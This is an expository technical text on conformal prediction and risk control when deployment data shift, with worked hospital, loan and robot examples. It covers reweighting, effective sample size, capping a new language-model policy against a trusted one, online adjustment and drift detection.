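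Unlike α, Γ describes the world, and the recorded data do not determine it. In a test on loans with known repayment, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that matched Γ = 3, and compared three models by their loss over the worst 5% of cases. With Γ set to 3, the estimated ranges ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, the method ranked every pair but got 16 of 120 wrong across this and a second tail level. The ranges also need a margin for sampling error. Without one, they contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of 20 trials for each model and tail level, even at the correct Γ. The proved margin requires known limits on the errors of the fitted models, so the certificate is not distribution-free.

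The bank can narrow the range by recovering some of the hidden outcomes. The most useful to recover are those whose probability is very uncertain and whose value would greatly change the loss. In the loan test, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, starting with the most useful, removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity for a fixed model and reserve, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random.

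A bank could also remove all the ambiguity by forecasting a 50% chance of default for everyone. Under squared error, this forecast has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the applicant repays, so its tail risk is known exactly. The fitted models had a higher loss over the worst 5% of cases, about 0.85 after the audits, but a lower average loss, about 0.135. The constant forecast also cannot help the bank decide who should get a loan.

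## When deployment cases differ from the calibration cases

Every guarantee so far requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The hospital in the earlier example had 900 adults and 100 children in its calibration set. Its promise of at least 7 fails for 2% of adults and 30% of children, or 4.8% of patients overall. If a nearby children's clinic closes and the share of children doubles to 20%, the failure rate rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, above the 5% allowed, even though the network, the policy and the risk to each individual patient stay the same.

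More calibration cases from before the closure would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the old failure rate more precise. Calibrating adults and children separately would have helped, because the floors of 8 for adults and 4 for children hold for any mix of the two. But this works only if the hospital named the right groups in advance. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the hospital knows about the change.

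### Reweighting the calibration cases

Suppose the hospital knows how much more or less common each kind of patient has become. Let w(x) be the new frequency of patients like x divided by the old one. It is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for children and 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, for adults. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the coverage of prediction sets by counting each calibration case in proportion to its weight. For a fixed policy, the same idea gives a weighted rank rule: announce the highest floor ν for which

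(weight of calibration cases with U_i < ν, plus w(x)) / (weight of all calibration cases, plus w(x)) ≤ α.

Here x is the new patient, whose weight counts as a failure. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rank rule.

In the example, the calibration cases have a total weight of 1,000. The 30 children with a utility below 7 have a total weight of 60, and the 18 adults with a utility below 7 have a total weight of 16. If the new patient is a child, the ratio for a floor of 7 is (60 + 16 + 2)/1,002, or 7.8%, which is too high. Only two of the children and at most 18 of the adults have a utility below 4, so the ratio for a floor of 4 is at most 2.2%. The hospital therefore lowers its promise from 7 to 4. Separate floors would do better, averaging 7.2 with the new mix.

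The proof is the same as the earlier counting argument, except that if we know the n + 1 patients but not which one is new, each is the new patient with probability proportional to their weight instead of 1/(n + 1). The weights that corrected for past treatment choices in the previous section work the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the rule to average losses by replacing the weight of failures with the weighted sum of losses, and w(x) in the numerator with w(x) times the largest possible loss.

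The rule assumes that patients with the same x have the same chance of each outcome as before. A COVID-19 epidemic breaks this assumption because a patient with a given X-ray is then more likely to have COVID-19. If the images of each condition still look the same and only the frequencies of the conditions have changed, the weights should depend on the condition instead of x. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover this case, called label shift, with the same weighted method.

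Hospitals seldom know the weights exactly, but they can estimate them from new X-rays without waiting for diagnoses. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If it gives a case the probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out of the rule. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90% and 5,000 random splits:

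| Test cases | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as calibration | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The data had only five input variables, and logistic regression happened to have exactly the right form for this shift. Even so, the random forest sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Weights for X-ray images would be much harder to estimate.

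Moderate errors in the weights can matter. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a result of Lei and Candès that using estimated weights reduces marginal coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error. If the hospital believes the new share of children is 15% when it is 20%, this limit is five percentage points, which equals the whole allowance.

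### How many cases remain

Unequal weights make the floor less reliable, because it depends heavily on a few cases. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 900 × 0.89² + 100 × 2², or about 1,111, so 1,000 cases are worth about 900. Larger changes cost much more:

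| New share of children | Weight of a child | Weight of an adult | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 900 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 360 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 100 |

In the wing experiment, coverage varied more between splits with the weighted method than with the unweighted one. Tibshirani and colleagues saw almost the same variation when they ran the unweighted method on data without a shift and used only n_eff calibration cases.

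For a high-confidence guarantee, the formula can be too optimistic because it does not depend on which patients fail. Pournaderi's bounds divide the sample size by the average weight among the 5% of new patients with the highest weights (for α = 0.05). When 20% of new patients are children, this top 5% are all children with a weight of 2, so 1,000 cases count as only about 500 instead of 900. Most failures in this hospital are among children, so the lower figure is more accurate.

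Pournaderi's result helps most when the change affects a small group. Suppose a subgroup grows from 0.05% of patients to 1%. Its members have a weight of about 21, so under earlier bounds based on the largest weight, 10,000 calibration cases would count as about 480. Under Pournaderi's result they count as about 1,900, because the subgroup is only a fifth of the 5% with the highest weights, and the average weight in that 5% is 5.2. An earlier method by Park and colleagues keeps each case with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. It retains about 480 cases here, and because the selection is random, two analysts with the same data can get different answers. Pournaderi's method uses every case and has no random step.

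### When only the size of the change is known

A hospital may not know which cases have become more common but still be willing to assume a limit on the overall change. The usual measure of that change is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the share of children rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.10.

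For the unweighted rule, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their work on conformal risk control that

E[loss of the new case] ≤ α + B × (TV(Z₁, Z_new) + … + TV(Z_n, Z_new)),

where Z_i is a calibration case with its outcome and B is the largest possible loss. For a failure rate, B is 1. Because the bound adds up the distances for all n calibration cases, it becomes useless very quickly. With 500 cases, a distance of 0.0001, or one patient in 10,000, adds five percentage points and doubles a 5% failure rate. With 1,000 cases, one patient in 20,000 is enough. For the change in the share of children, the bound is 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 100.05, although a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

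The sum arises because the proof replaces every calibration case with a draw from the new distribution and adds a term for each replacement. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one source, replacing only the new case gives a smaller penalty. The chance of failure then changes by at most the TV distance, so the failure rate is at most α + TV. In the example, this bound is 15%, while the true rate is 7.6%. A hospital that wants to use this bound to keep its failure rate within 5% after a change of 0.01 must calibrate at α = 0.04. If the change is 0.05 or more, the bound cannot guarantee a 5% failure rate at any positive α.

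When the data drift gradually, recent cases resemble new ones more closely than older cases do, so *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives older cases smaller weights, fixed in advance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the earlier paper's guarantee that coverage falls below its target by at most a weighted average of distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases changes when the new case swaps places with a calibration case.

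Suppose 500 calibration cases are from last year, with a distance of 0.10, and 500 are from this month, with a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most 5.5 percentage points. Giving last year's cases a weight of 0.1 reduces this bound to 1.8 points and leaves an effective sample of about 600. If nothing has changed, the weights do not harm coverage. The hospital still has to supply the distances, and it cannot learn from old data how far next month's patients will differ.

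### When the new policy causes the change

Sometimes the decision maker causes the change. If a company trains a language model to give fuller medical answers, the new answers will differ from those it used to measure the old model's error rate. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on the company being able to compute how likely each model is to produce a given answer. The company therefore knows the weights, as long as the questions come from the same source as before.

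The method needs a trusted policy π₀ whose average loss is already at most α, and a new policy π₁ trained for better performance. It combines them with a cap β on the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

No action can then have more than β times its old probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small cap gives the trusted policy and a very large one gives the new policy. Here is an invented example with three actions:

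| Cap β | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (trusted policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 50 (new policy) | 10% | 40% | 50% |

To choose the cap, the company works from cautious to bold:

1. Run the trusted policy and record the loss for each case.
2. List possible caps in increasing order.
3. For each cap, weight every recorded case by π_β/π₀, the ratio of its action's new probability to its old one.
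4. Add an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, and compute the weighted average loss.
5. Stop when this average first exceeds α, and use the last cap that passed.

Suppose action C causes harm 60% of the time and the other actions never do. The trusted policy picks C in ten of 1,000 cases, and six of those ten result in harm. At α = 0.05, a cap of 1 passes with a weighted loss of 3.5%, and a cap of 10 fails with 11.5%. If the caps on the list are spaced closely enough, the search stops at a cap of about 2.6. The resulting policy picks C about 7% of the time and causes harm in 4.3% of cases, compared with 30% for the new policy. At this cap, the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 190.

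The company can use the capped policy without retraining either model. It can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), repeating until it accepts one. When the cap is low, many rejections are likely, so it is faster to draw from the trusted policy with a matching acceptance rule.

The guarantee is marginal, and its limit is slightly above α. The expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) × ε, where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case replaces another. For α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is just under 6%. This bound is possible because raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The theorem assumes exact weights, so it does not fully cover the experiments, which estimate the largest weight from samples and, in later rounds, treat all the earlier policies as one mixture.

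### Losses that can rise with caution

Searching from cautious to bold also extends conformal risk control to losses that do not always fall as the policy becomes more cautious. The standard rule picks the boldest setting with an acceptable average loss, while *Conformal Policy Control* also requires every more cautious setting to have an acceptable average loss. The expected loss is then at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast any case's loss changes with the setting and ε is the average change in the chosen setting when one case replaces another.

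The older remedy replaces each case's loss with its worst value across all more cautious settings. This is stricter, because different cases may have their worst values at different settings. Neither version helps with the earlier search for a threshold that guarantees a utility of 7, since both require the most cautious setting to be safe.

The medical experiment used about 4,850 questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the system deleted claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. For example, if an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, and the threshold removes five of the true ones, the share rises from 20% to 40%.

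Over 25 random splits, the new rule met every target from 0.5% to 10%. It kept at least as many true claims as the older remedy and Learn then Test, and often many more. Learn then Test is more cautious partly because it gives a stronger, high-confidence guarantee. The new rule's theorem also helps little here, because the loss jumps whenever a claim disappears, which makes K very large or infinite. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether reference answers supported the claims, so the accuracy of the measured error rate depends on those judgements.

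### Active learning and sequence design

Two further experiments test the capped policy. The first involves active learning, in which a model chooses which cases to label next, usually those it is least sure about. It used data on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending, with artificial rules that made unusual records likely to be infeasible. Starting from 48 labelled records, about ten of them for calibration, the capped policy kept infeasible choices within the 20% target while its prediction error fell. On some datasets its error ended up lower than the uncapped policy's, perhaps partly because infeasible records had noisier labels in this set-up.

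The sequence design task was to improve strings of 32 symbols under rules meant to resemble those of protein engineering. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed changes and learned from the results over 20 rounds. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The cap kept that share under control, and with caps somewhat above 60% the best designs were slightly better than without one, probably because fewer trials were wasted. A 60% cap makes sense when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work at the 5% a hospital needs.

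### Adjusting after each outcome

If a hospital knows nothing about the coming change but learns the outcome of each decision, it can adjust its policy as it goes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single number λ that makes decisions bolder as it rises. After each case with loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, the update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is now the target for the average loss and η is the step size. The hospital could send patients home when the predicted probability of a normal X-ray is above 1 − λ and count a utility below 4 as a loss of 1. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each failure lowers λ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes.

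Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after t cases is exactly ε + (λ₁ − λ_{t+1})/(ηt). It can exceed ε only if λ has fallen, and λ cannot fall far if a cautious enough policy is safe. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that, whenever λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K cases in a row, the average loss over those cases is at most ε. Then

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

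The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary picks. In the example, λ = 0 means testing everyone, which never gives less than 4, so λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. If λ starts at 0.2, the failure rate is at most 26% after 100 patients, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000.

This limit applies to a running average, so the hospital has no certificate for the next patient. Failures can also come in clusters. After 10,000 patients in a row without a failure, λ reaches 5.2, although everyone is already sent home at λ = 1. If an epidemic then starts, there could be about 440 failures in a row before the policy changes, and the average failure rate would still be below 5%. Capping λ at 1 prevents this build-up without weakening the bound.

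Lekeufack and colleagues tested the update on a simulated robot that crosses a square among pedestrians from a real video. The number λ set how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes |
| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | Yes |
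| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrives | No |

The controller was faster than the prediction sets because it reacted only to pedestrians who affected its route. But this result comes from one scene, and the collision at the smallest step size shows that bounding the average does not prevent a single serious failure.

According to *Conformal Policy Control*, work in 2024 used related online methods for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good designs with few trials, and for robots that learn by imitating people. These methods also bound a long-run average. *Conformal Policy Control* instead sets a limit on the expected loss before the first new action is taken, but it needs a trusted policy and stable conditions.

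### Detecting drift

A hospital that keeps a fixed certificate can watch for signs that the certificate no longer holds. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends conformal martingales, which work like a series of fair bets against exchangeability. The hospital starts with 1 imaginary unit of money and bets on each new case, for instance on how it ranks among the earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a change. This guarantee holds even if the hospital checks after every patient.

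A simpler bet of the same kind works if the hospital knows the old rates. To detect a failure rate above 5%, it can multiply its money by 1.6 after each failure and by 0.968 after each success. If the share of children doubles and the failure rate rises to 7.6%, the money reaches 20 after roughly 500 patients. The hospital could also bet on the share of children, multiplying its money by 2 for each child and by 0.89 for each adult. The money then reaches 20 after only about 70 patients, and the hospital doesn't need to observe outcomes. But it has to know which feature to watch, and many changes in the mix of patients are harmless.

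Some changes do not alter the distribution of the inputs. Suppose a new infection is dangerous but its X-rays look normal. The estimated weights are then all close to 1, and a test on the images detects no shift. The policy sends these patients home with a promise of 10. Only follow-up can reveal the problem, after some of them have already come to harm.

No calculation on the old held-out cases could have prevented this. The same 1,000 cases could precede a year without the infection or a year when it is common, and the hospital would compute the same floor either way. To be valid in both years, the floor would have to allow for an illness that appears nowhere in the data. Even testing everyone guarantees a utility of 4 only for the four conditions in the table.
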